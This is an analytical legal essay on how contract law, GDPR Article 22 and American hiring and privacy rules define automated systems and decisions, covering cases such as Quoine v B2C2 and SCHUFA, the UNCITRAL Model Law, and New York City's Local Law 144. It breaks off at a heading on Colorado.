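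In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own trading program, which lost its connection to outside prices, and the list of orders thinned out. The exchange's software then calculated that two traders who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was Boonen's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

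Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the two traders had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 must have known. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, but if that were decisive, anyone who traded by computer would be immune from the law of mistake. The majority therefore asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known when he set the price that it would "only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he meant to exploit that. They also considered anything that he or whoever ran the software learned before the trades. Boonen had mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so the contracts stood, and Quoine was liable for reversing the trades.

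The ruling is a limited guide, even in Singapore. The majority thought the traders had been wrong about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of the contract. That alone might have defeated the main form of Quoine's argument, but the majority still considered B2C2's knowledge. One of the five judges dissented.

The majority relied heavily on the fact that B2C2's program was deterministic. They used the word to mean both that the program always produces the same output from the same input and that it "will do just what it was programmed to do". Both were true of Boonen's program, which used the number 10 because he had typed it in. With a language model, the first can be nearly true when the second is not. An engineer can set up a model to give the same answer to the same request nearly every time, but nobody will have chosen that answer, such as the price an AI agent offers for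 a second-hand car.

The court's method would therefore only partly work for a program that nobody wrote line by line. It could still cover a user who sees an agent buying obviously mispriced goods and lets it continue, or one who tells it to look for pricing errors. It would be hard to apply if the agent worked out that a $15 laptop was a mistake, recorded this in its reasoning and bought ten. No person would have known about the mistake, and the program's records would not count as a person's knowledge unless a court decided that the user should have expected such behaviour. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of mistake after this litigation, is about programs of this kind.

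Quoine had also proposed testing whether both sides would have agreed to the deal if they had met on a trading floor just before it. The majority rejected this as "wholly artificial", since the parties had chosen to trade without a last look. That is a fair answer for deterministic software, but the test has one advantage for AI agents, because it does not require anyone to identify a programmer.

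### The "automated system" of 2024

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law put automated contracting on its work programme in 2021, the year after the Singapore ruling. In July 2024 it adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may enact if they wish. The Model Law applies to an "automated system", meaning a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". It explicitly covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems.

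UNCITRAL (2025) explained in its guide to the law that the word "necessary" prevents a system from falling outside the definition merely because a human oversees it. UETA's definition depends on whether anyone reviewed the action, while the newer one depends on whether the system could have acted alone. The newer definition therefore covers a shopping agent even when the user approves every basket. Congress also defined the autodialer by its capacity, with chaotic results, but that definition exposed callers to damages of $500 a call. The newer definition mainly protects contracts from challenge, so a broad reading does little harm.

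The drafters also avoided the term "autonomous", because it might imply that software has a will of its own, and did not use "artificial intelligence". UETA's drafters had denied that their electronic agents had any volition. Their international successors took the same view a quarter of a century later, although the systems had changed a good deal.

The Model Law is more explicit about errors. Article 7 lets the parties agree on who an automated system's actions are attributed to. Without an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Article 8, which countries may leave out, prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A court can apply this test without asking about a programmer.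 The first condition may get harder to meet, however, because mistakes by AI agents become more reasonable to expect as people hear about more of them.

### "Custodial user agents"

On June 29, 2026, U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, and he formally introduced it on July 21. The bill would give users of online platforms with more than 50 million American customers the right to have an agent of their choice shop or manage accounts for them. The draft calls this a "custodial user agent", which it defines as a "software-based agent that is expressly authorized by a user" to deal with the platform for that user in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner".

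This definition depends on permission, not on technique or human involvement. It does not mention artificial intelligence, so a simple script could qualify. It also makes good conduct part of the definition, so an agent that keeps no records is arguably not a custodial user agent, and would lose the right of access but also escape the duties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the bill is written for agents that enter through a special interface, and does not cover an agent that takes over the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user.

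The draft brings back some of the agency law that UETA's drafters left out. A summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) called for "fiduciary-like" behaviour. The agent would have to act with ordinary care, keep records of what it does, put the user's interests before its own, and follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations. No contract or terms of service could waive these duties. The draft places them on the agent, which is software, but the company behind it must take "reasonable measures" to ensure compliance. The company is responsible for the agent's violations when there is "a pattern or practice" of them, so one mistaken purchase would probably not be enough.

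The law professor Ellen Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, supported the aim of preventing "double agents" that secretly work for the platform. But she doubted that anyone could yet verify an agent's loyalty, because an honest mistake about what a shopper wants might look just like a choice that favours the agent's maker. Davis Wright Tremaine found that Senator Warner's bill would not settle when an agent binds its user, or who bears the loss if the agent makes a mistake. In July 2026 the bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee.

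Others think existing law already covers most of this. The Future of Privacy Forum argued that UETA's broad, technology-neutral definition applies to AI shopping, and described how companies limit their risk under it with confirmation prompts, spending limits and logs. It accepted that greater autonomy would bring new legal problems. The case for waiting is reasonably strong while people still approve most purchases, but weaker for agents that buy on their own, because "existing law" then means the general law of mistake and a developer's terms of service.

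### Two chairs or twenty

Suppose a user in Ohio tells a shopping agent to buy two folding chairs at $40 each. The agent misreads "two" as "twenty" and sends the order to an online furniture shop, whose own software accepts it.

If the agent buys the chairs overnight without asking, both programs are electronic agents, and section 14 makes the $800 purchase a contract. The special right in section 10 does not apply, because the user made no error and the agent was not the shop's. The user would have a stronger case under the law of mistake if the shop had reason to know something was wrong, but it probably didn't, since plenty of cafés and churches buy twenty folding chairs. Article 8 of the Model Law would give the same result. The user could return the chairs if the shop's policy allowed it, and might then try to recover any remaining loss from the agent's maker. The user would have a better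 argument against the shop if the agent had ordered twenty refrigerators for a studio flat.

If the agent first shows the user a basket that reads "Folding chair, 20, $800", and the user taps "approve" without looking, an individual has acted at the time under the federal wording, so the software is arguably not an electronic agent for the purchase itself. That classification makes almost no difference to the contract, which rests on an ordinary click, but the approval matters a great deal in a dispute because the user had a clear chance to catch the error. Under the European test of decisions "based solely on automated processing", by contrast, human involvement can determine whether the rule applies at all.

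The user's approval helps the developer only if the screen was accurate. If it showed two chairs and the agent then ordered twenty, the user approved a different purchase. The shop saw only an order for twenty, so it would still have a good case for enforcing the contract. The user would have a much stronger complaint against the developer, though the terms of service could still block it.

### Validity and blame

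The validity rule probably lasted because almost nobody wants to defeat it. Buyers and sellers both benefit when automated contracts hold, and classifying a program as an electronic agent doesn't trigger a licence requirement or expose its owner to a fine. A definition that covers too many programs therefore does little harm, and people have little to gain from gaming it.

The rule on responsibility for errors has not aged as well as the definition. The drafters left responsibility with the user because they assumed the user had set the program's limits and could predict what it would do within them. The definition still covers today's agents, but that assumption no longer holds for many of their users. A legislature could keep the 1999 definition and add a rule on who pays when an agent departs from its instructions. Article 8 comes closest to such a rule, but it divides the loss only between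 the two parties to the contract, and the company that made the agent is usually neither of them.

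## Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Under UETA, it mattered little whether an individual had reviewed a program's actions, because the contract usually held either way. Human involvement matters far more under European data protection law. If a bank's software turns down a loan application and no person plays a real part, the law forbids the refusal unless one of three exceptions applies. If an employee makes the decision with the software's help, that prohibition does not apply. A bank can therefore change which rules it must follow by having an employee make the final decision.

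### A rule for future computers

The wording comes from France. In 1974 the press revealed that the government planned to connect its files on every citizen through a single identifier, in a project called SAFARI. The scandal led to a data protection law that also covered automated decisions, which earlier laws, such as the one in the German state of Hesse, had ignored. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces how that happened. The government's bill of August 1976 would have stopped courts and public authorities from making completely automated decisions. Parliament extended the ban to private companies.

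Article 2 of the 1978 law prohibited administrative or private decisions involving an assessment of human behaviour from having as their "sole basis" automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. The sentence about court judgments omitted "sole", so a judge could not use such a profile even as one factor among several.

The legislators had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would lose their "humane character". They admitted that human decisions could also be wrong, but they saw a danger of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". Djeffal found that they were describing a distant scenario, not a particular system. Few other countries followed, and the first international treaty on data protection, which the Council of Europe opened in 1981, did not mention automated decisions.

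The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, took up the French rule in 1990 when it proposed a data protection directive, a law that every member state must write into its own legal system. It first suggested a ban without exceptions. In its 1992 explanation of the revised draft, the Commission warned that powerful institutions might judge people on their "data shadow" alone. It also described a future danger from expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by applying rules people had written down. Their results would have an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and a human decision-maker might give them too much weight.

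The Commission was therefore already worried about an official who is present but simply trusts the machine. Its commentary allowed software to assist a decision, but would not have let an employer reject a job applicant solely on the basis of a computerised psychological test. The phrase "based solely on" fits that case well if it refers to the grounds for the decision, but badly if it means that no person took part. Most of the later disputes stem from this ambiguity.

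The European Parliament and the national governments then added exceptions, and the governments reportedly disagreed about whether to have a rule at all. Article 15 of the 1995 Directive gave people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects if it was "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as work performance, creditworthiness or conduct. A company could automate a decision about a contract if it granted the person's request or provided suitable protection, such as a chance to put their point of view. National law could authorise other automated decisions.

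### Seldom enforced

Every member state now had the rule, but it rarely helped people, and a German case shows why. A woman who had trouble financing a car because of wrong information from SCHUFA, the country's leading credit agency, wanted to know how it had calculated her score. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice held that scoring counted as an automated decision only if whoever was responsible for the decision acted on the score without any further substantive review. A score that merely informed a person's final decision did not count. SCHUFA fell outside the rule because it made no decision itself, and a bank could stay outside it if an employee also considered other information.

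The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the Directive in May 2018, kept the phrase. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that has legal or similarly significant effects. It is broader than the Directive's Article 15 in that the processing no longer has to evaluate personal aspects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The Commission had ruled out a consent exception in the 1990s. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

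The GDPR also allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, which made the definition worth arguing about. But the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, first ruled on Article 22 only in December 2023, more than 28 years after the Directive. Enforcement may be increasing. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

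### The employee who clicks "approve"

The EU's data protection regulators interpreted "solely" to include some decisions that a human approves with a click. Their joint committee, then called the Article 29 Working Party, said in guidelines revised in February 2018 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Working Party also expected companies to record in their risk assessments how far people were involved and at what stage.

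A Dutch appeal court applied much the same idea to Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers whom its software suspected of fraud. Uber said that a team of employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the employees' part to be much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not explained what the reviewers were qualified to do or shown that they had spoken to the drivers.

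The guidelines make it much harder to get around the word "solely", but they are also hard to enforce. If a reviewer agrees with the software in 99 of 100 cases, the reviewer may never read the files, or the software may be good and the reviewer may read all of them. A regulator can't tell which from the agreement rate alone. A better check would be to add some deliberately wrong recommendations to the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer approves, but Article 22 doesn't require companies to do that. Financial regulators have a related difficulty with traders who approve a computer's orders by hand.

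A test of the reviewer is also of limited use when the company with the reviewer is not the company whose software matters, as is usually the case in consumer credit.

### *SCHUFA*: the score becomes the decision

SCHUFA predicts how likely a person is to repay, by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics, and sells the result to banks and shops. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known in the case as OQ after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase some entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as business secrets. It said that it only sent information to its customers, who made the decisions themselves.

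Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal was a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. It asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

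The Court answered on December 7, 2023, in case C-634/21. It divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under its preamble a decision "may include a measure", so the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling. As for the effects, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, according to the Wiesbaden court. The Court therefore concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score itself significantly affects the applicant.

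The Court then defended this reading by pointing to the rule's purpose, since treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection and encourage companies to circumvent the rule. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the applicant never objects. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. A German provision on scoring might have supplied one, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the provision was valid, and the Court left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

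The Court left the meaning of "solely" unchanged but placed the decision at an earlier point, where no person was involved. A bank could still have an employee consider each application carefully, but the agency could no longer rely on that review to show that the decision was not solely automated.

This was a sensible answer to the gap, but it created an odd definition, under which SCHUFA's score is or isn't a decision depending on what its customers do with it. The same score from the same software may be a decision when one bank rejects everyone below 50, but not when another bank treats it as one of ten considerations. SCHUFA may not know how a given customer uses the score. The Court also did not define "strongly", because on the facts before it the score nearly always settled the matter.

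### Explanations in Vienna and Hamburg

The Court built on this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. She wanted to know why. The GDPR entitles people subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the credit agency considers something a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

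In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 after its software rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit records and the company did not explain properly when customers asked why. This was an easier case than *SCHUFA* because the company's own software rejected the applications without human involvement. The two cases make coverage by Article 22 useful in practice, because a person it covers can ask what happened. Someone an employee refused with one click may get only a form letter, unless a regulator finds that the employee's involvement was merely token.

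### Finding the decision

Two years before *SCHUFA*, the computer scientist Reuben Binns and the legal scholar Michael Veale argued that Article 22 is hard to apply to processes with several stages, because its wording suggests one decision at one moment. A large employer, for example, might use one program to discard applicants without a required qualification and another to rank the rest, then have a recruiter interview the top 20. The recruiter's choice among those 20 is a human decision, but no person considers the applicant ranked 21st.

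Binns and Veale pointed out that a process with several stages can be automated for some people and not for others, even if the company describes it as a single procedure with human oversight. They also asked whether an early stage counts as significant because it *could* lead to a refusal or only when it does. Software that sends one application in ten to a stricter human review refuses nobody, but it may make refusal much more likely for those applicants. They doubted that courts or regulators could find interpretations that were clear, fair and consistent across many realistic cases.

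*SCHUFA* resolves part of this, since an early automated step can now be the decision, but it leaves unclear which steps count. A fraud flag, a ranking of customer files or a program that extracts dates from a CV may influence what happens to a person. If every influential output is a decision, Article 22 covers a great deal of ordinary office software. If only outputs that nearly determine the outcome count, a company can split one strong score into five weaker ones, none of which a reviewer draws on strongly. It is also unclear whether a lender that calculates its own scores is in the same position as SCHUFA. The Court's broad reading of "decision" would cover an in-house score, but its argument about a gap in protection when one company scores and another decides would not apply.

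Djeffal had suggested in 2020 that Article 22 obliges a company to design the whole system, including the software, the staff and the complaints procedure, around people's rights and interests. This would make it less important exactly where in the process the decision is made. The threshold question would remain, though, because a company has this duty only if it makes the kind of decision Article 22 covers.

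### "No meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then rewrote this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation when human involvement is or isn't meaningful.

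The new wording puts the regulators' guidance on token review into the statute, so a UK lender can't argue that a single click by a human reviewer takes a decision outside the definition. The Act also lets ministers update the test without a new statute, a power that French, European and American drafters did not include in their laws from the 1970s to the 1990s.

But the Act relaxed the rule that applies to these decisions. Automated decisions with significant effects are now generally lawful in Britain if the company informs the person, lets them make representations, and allows them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter regime survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The British definition therefore covers more decisions with token human review, but places fewer restrictions on the companies that make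 them. This may be a reasonable trade, because a lender that only has to offer human review afterwards has less reason to pretend that a person made the original decision.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own revision in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. Article 22 would permit automated decisions "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applied, and would no longer mention a right. The exception for contracts would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than" by a machine.

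At present, a company that relies on a contract to justify an automated decision must show that automation is necessary, and regulators read this requirement narrowly. In their 2018 guidelines, they accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to make a shortlist. A lender with a few hundred applications a week could presumably hire someone to read them, so it would find necessity harder to show.

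Supporters of the change want legal certainty. They think a company that offers instant loans online should not lose the exception merely because a person could have done the same work more slowly. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, called the change the proposal's most useful clarification of Article 22. The article argues more generally that regulators interpret the GDPR too broadly and that only binding text will restrain them.

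AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), which sets out the position of the Austrian Chamber of Labour's Brussels office, opposed the change and described the current law as a general prohibition that the Commission wanted to abandon. The digital rights network EDRi, another opponent, called Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions in *The Digital Omnibus*.

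The opponents overstate the formal change, since "only where" still forbids everything outside the exceptions and the Commission kept the right to human intervention. They are probably right about the effect on private companies, because nearly every loan, insurance policy and job involves a contract. If the contract exception applies even when a person could have made the decision, it would cover most automated refusals, and a person would get involved only after the applicant asked.

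The Council, in which the national governments negotiate, appeared to remove the changes to Article 22 in its first compromise, of February 20, 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By May it had taken up the rewrite again, but with the phrase "right not to be subject" restored. Barczentewicz read this as preserving the prohibition that the Court had found in *SCHUFA*. The clarification about contracts had moved to recital 38, part of the explanatory preamble, which can influence judges but does not bind them like an article. The Council of the European Union (2026) kept it there in June, with wording that a human's ability to take the decision "does not prevent the controller" from automating it. Companies would have to choose the less intrusive of equally effective automated methods.

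Barczentewicz also objected that the May draft would let the European Data Protection Board, the Working Party's successor, specify the criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. The GDPR already gives the Board much the same task, so this seems a smaller change than Barczentewicz implies.

The governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* focuses on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, which had been the main points of conflict. The June wording on Article 22 may have changed by October.

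Parliament has to settle its own position before the two can negotiate, and Rudl expected that in February 2027. The June joint draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled many amendments. The Austrian privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 on data protection and privacy alone for its *Ranking* (2026).

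The debate in Brussels has been about when a company may automate decisions. The Commission's proposal leaves the word "solely" unchanged, so a company that finds the exceptions inconvenient can still try to avoid the rule by having an employee click to approve automated decisions.

### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a €5,000 loan. A credit agency's software gives her 38 points out of 100, and the lender's system recommends refusing anyone below 50. An employee who has not disagreed with the system all year opens the woman's file, sees the score and the recommendation, and clicks "refuse" after ten seconds.

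| Test | The lender's refusal | The agency's score |
|---|---|---|
| French law of 1978 | Covered if the score amounts to a profile, since the refusal has no other basis | Not covered, because the agency refuses nobody |
| 1995 Directive, on the German reading of 2014 | Covered, because the employee examined nothing of substance | Not covered |
| GDPR after *SCHUFA* | Covered, because the review was a token | Covered, because the lender draws strongly on it |
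| UK law since the 2025 Act | Probably covered, because ten seconds is hardly meaningful | Unclear, because *SCHUFA* does not bind British courts |

The French law would have forbidden the refusal. Under the Directive, the lender could have relied on the contract exception if it gave her a chance to present her case. Under the GDPR, the lender would probably argue that the automated refusal was necessary for a contract. The agency has no contract with her, so it would have to rely on her dealings with the lender, her explicit consent or a national law. In Britain, the lender could lawfully refuse her, but would have to tell her about the automated decision and let her ask for a person to reconsider it.

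If the employee reads the applicant's bank statements, telephones her about a missed payment and then refuses the loan, the refusal falls outside all four tests. The score may still be a decision by the agency under *SCHUFA* if the lender's staff nearly always reach the result the score indicated.

The case is harder if an AI system reads the bank statements itself and writes a two-page memo that recommends refusal and gives sensible reasons. The employee spends twenty minutes on the memo, finds it convincing and agrees. That looks like real involvement, and a British court might well accept it. The EU regulators would ask whether the employee considered the underlying data or only the memo. Under the literal French wording, the refusal would still have a single basis, the machine's memo. If the Court extended its reasoning in *SCHUFA* to a lender's own software, the twenty minutes would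 hardly matter, because the employee drew strongly on the memo.

In 1992 the Commission worried that people might trust the answers of expert systems too much. As software improves, a careful reviewer has good reason to trust its answers and will agree with nearly all of them. The *SCHUFA* test would then cover more of these decisions, including some that the employee reviewed properly. A test based only on whether a person took part would cover none of them.

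## "Automated decision tools" in American law

A law can also apply to a tool based on how much it influences a decision, whether or not a person makes the final choice. The Court of Justice moved toward this approach in *SCHUFA* by considering how strongly a lender drew on a score. New York City wrote such a test into a hiring law in 2021, and California and Colorado later drafted their own for a wider range of decisions, including loans, housing and health care. In all three places, officials narrowed the original wording before enforcing it.

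### Three situations in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) regulates the "automated employment decision tool", a computational process built on at least one of four techniques: machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. The process must produce "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. The employer must also use that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" when screening people for jobs or promotions. The definition therefore combines tests of technique, function and human involvement. The law also gives examples of harmless tools, such as the calculator and the spreadsheet.

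An employer with a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and post a summary on its website. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, but no result makes the tool unlawful under this law. Penalties run up to $1,500 for each violation, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

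The phrase "substantially assist" could cover almost any score that a recruiter looks at. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, published two drafts and took comments from employers, vendors and advocacy groups before it settled on a narrower meaning. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment. The rule covers early screening, so a company needs an audit for a tool that sorts résumés even if people make the final choice.

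The second situation is the easiest to avoid. If an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30% each, the law applies. If each gets a third, the law doesn't apply, though the score will still settle many close cases. An employer could also take two scores from the same tool, one for skills and one for experience, and give each 30% and an interview 40%. The interview would then be the heaviest criterion, even though the tool's scores made up 60% of the total. Many recruiters probably assign no weights and form an impression from the score and the résumé together.

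The Department also defined the law's four techniques together, as mathematical methods that produce a prediction or classification and for which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their weights. A draft had added a condition about how developers refined the model, such as by using training and testing data. According to Mondaq's *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*, dropping that condition brought more tools under the law. But the law still doesn't cover a program that awards points for degrees and experience on a scale written by a manager, even if it rejects the same people as a trained model would. The first draft of the EU's AI Act also relied on a list of techniques.

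Whether the law applies depends on an employer's own hiring process, so the employer can decide for itself that it doesn't. Two employers can lease identical software, and only the one that gives the score more weight than any other factor needs an audit. The law places no duties on the vendor. An employer doesn't have to report its conclusion to anyone, and applicants have no formal procedure for challenging it.

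### Eighteen audit reports

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators at Cornell University checked whether a random sample of 391 employers had published the postings that the law requires (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024). The sample came mostly from companies that hired recent Cornell graduates or ranked among the top providers of internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might. They didn't apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

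The researchers checked the students' findings and counted 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues gave seven possible explanations for a missing posting. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have kept a completed audit private to limit its legal risk. It may have notified applicants by post or e-mail, which is lawful and would explain a missing notice but not a missing audit. Or it may have put the documents where the students could not find them. The researchers used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody can calculate how many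 employers are breaking the law because nobody knows which ones it covers.

Of the 26 employers that responded to the researchers' e-mails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, though the replies don't show how many had no tool and how many had one they considered outside the definition. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its software was not an automated employment decision tool. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, which might count as a success for the law.

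The missing postings show that even a determined applicant will rarely find an audit. This is a serious failure even if every employer in the sample obeyed the law, because the Council relied on applicants seeing the results and choosing employers accordingly. The city keeps no central register, so even professionals struggled to count the reports. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black reported finding five companies' results about ten weeks after enforcement began, although Wright and colleagues had found 14 employers' reports within about a month.

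The audits that employers did post were suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an "impact ratio" by dividing one group's selection or scoring rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and American discrimination practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the study fell below it. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have some financial reason to withhold a bad audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit that cites a bad ratio could cost far more.

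### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Department reviewed the postings of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the Department. In one call, a city operator told the tester to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

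The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. The 17 problems therefore concern the quality of those companies' audits and postings, and provide no information about employers that had decided the law did not cover them.

The Department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That may be true, but the law produces very little evidence either way, since the Department mostly waits for complaints and rejected applicants seldom know that a tool scored them. The Department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the Department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko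 and Schmidt report that the Department has this power but rarely uses it.

### A paragraph about a candidate

The Council wrote "simplified output" to describe what programs produce when they give an applicant a number or a label. A language model can instead write a short description, such as "Six years in hospital billing, two job changes in the past year, strong written English." The city's rule doesn't make clear whether such a description counts as simplified output.

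The Department defined the term as a prediction or classification, and its examples include a recommendation on whether to interview someone. A paragraph that ends "likely to do well in this role" would therefore count, whatever its length. The rule also mentions tags that assign a skill to a candidate, so "strong written English" arguably counts. A bare summary of the résumé makes no prediction, but it may still fall within the definition, because the Department excluded only tools that translate or transcribe existing text, such as a recorded interview.

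Even if the paragraph counts, an auditor would struggle to test it. Under the rule, auditors must compare either the share of each group that the tool selects or classifies, or the share that scores above the median, but a paragraph has no score from which to calculate a median. The auditor could count how many people in each group went on to an interview, but that would reflect the recruiter's decisions as well as the model's output. An employer that wanted to avoid the audit could tell the model to omit scores and recommendations, though the summary might still steer the recruiter by what it put first or left out.

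### California: from "facilitate" to "replace"

The California Consumer Privacy Act authorises the state's privacy agency to write rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" but does not define the term. According to the privacy software vendor Syrenis, the agency's draft of December 2023 covered any software that processed personal information and used computation, as all or part of a system, to make a decision or "facilitate human decisionmaking". A search engine that helped a manager look up an employee's file might have met that definition.

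The California Privacy Protection Agency's formal proposal of November 2024, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), was a little narrower. It covered technology that used computation to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". To "substantially facilitate" meant using the output as "a key factor", for example when a reviewer treated a score as a primary reason for a decision.

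The proposal exempted calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and similar tools, but only if they did none of these three things. Two examples showed that the same program could be covered or exempt depending on how it was used. A business that ran regressions in a spreadsheet to find the traits its best managers shared, and then promoted junior staff who had those traits, was using automated decisionmaking technology. A manager who used a spreadsheet to add up colleagues' ratings before choosing whom to promote was not.

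The proposal met strong opposition. One commenter argued in the California Privacy Protection Agency's public file that the agency had authority only over automated decisions and was trying to regulate human ones. The commenter called "automated decisionmaking" a term of art from European privacy law. Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

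The agency then changed "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace", which it defined as using a technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". For a person's involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions are close to the European guidelines on token review, but the European regulators also looked at whether the reviewer had any real influence on results, which California's conditions do not clearly require. The software would probably fall outside the definition if a trained recruiter read every file and agreed with the software every time.

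The California Privacy Protection Agency explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it wanted to focus on a higher-risk use "at this time", simplify compliance and align with other jurisdictions, and that it might revisit the definition. It also deleted its definition of "artificial intelligence", reasoning that the privacy rules could apply to AI whether or not they mentioned it. It kept the list of exempt tools, still on the condition that they do not replace human decisionmaking, but deleted the two spreadsheet examples.

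The changes lowered the projected ten-year cost to business from $10 billion to $4.8 billion, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*. Those figures cover the whole package, including cybersecurity audits, so the new definition accounts for only part of the saving. The board adopted the rules in July 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions by January 1, 2027.

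### Colorado's second attempt

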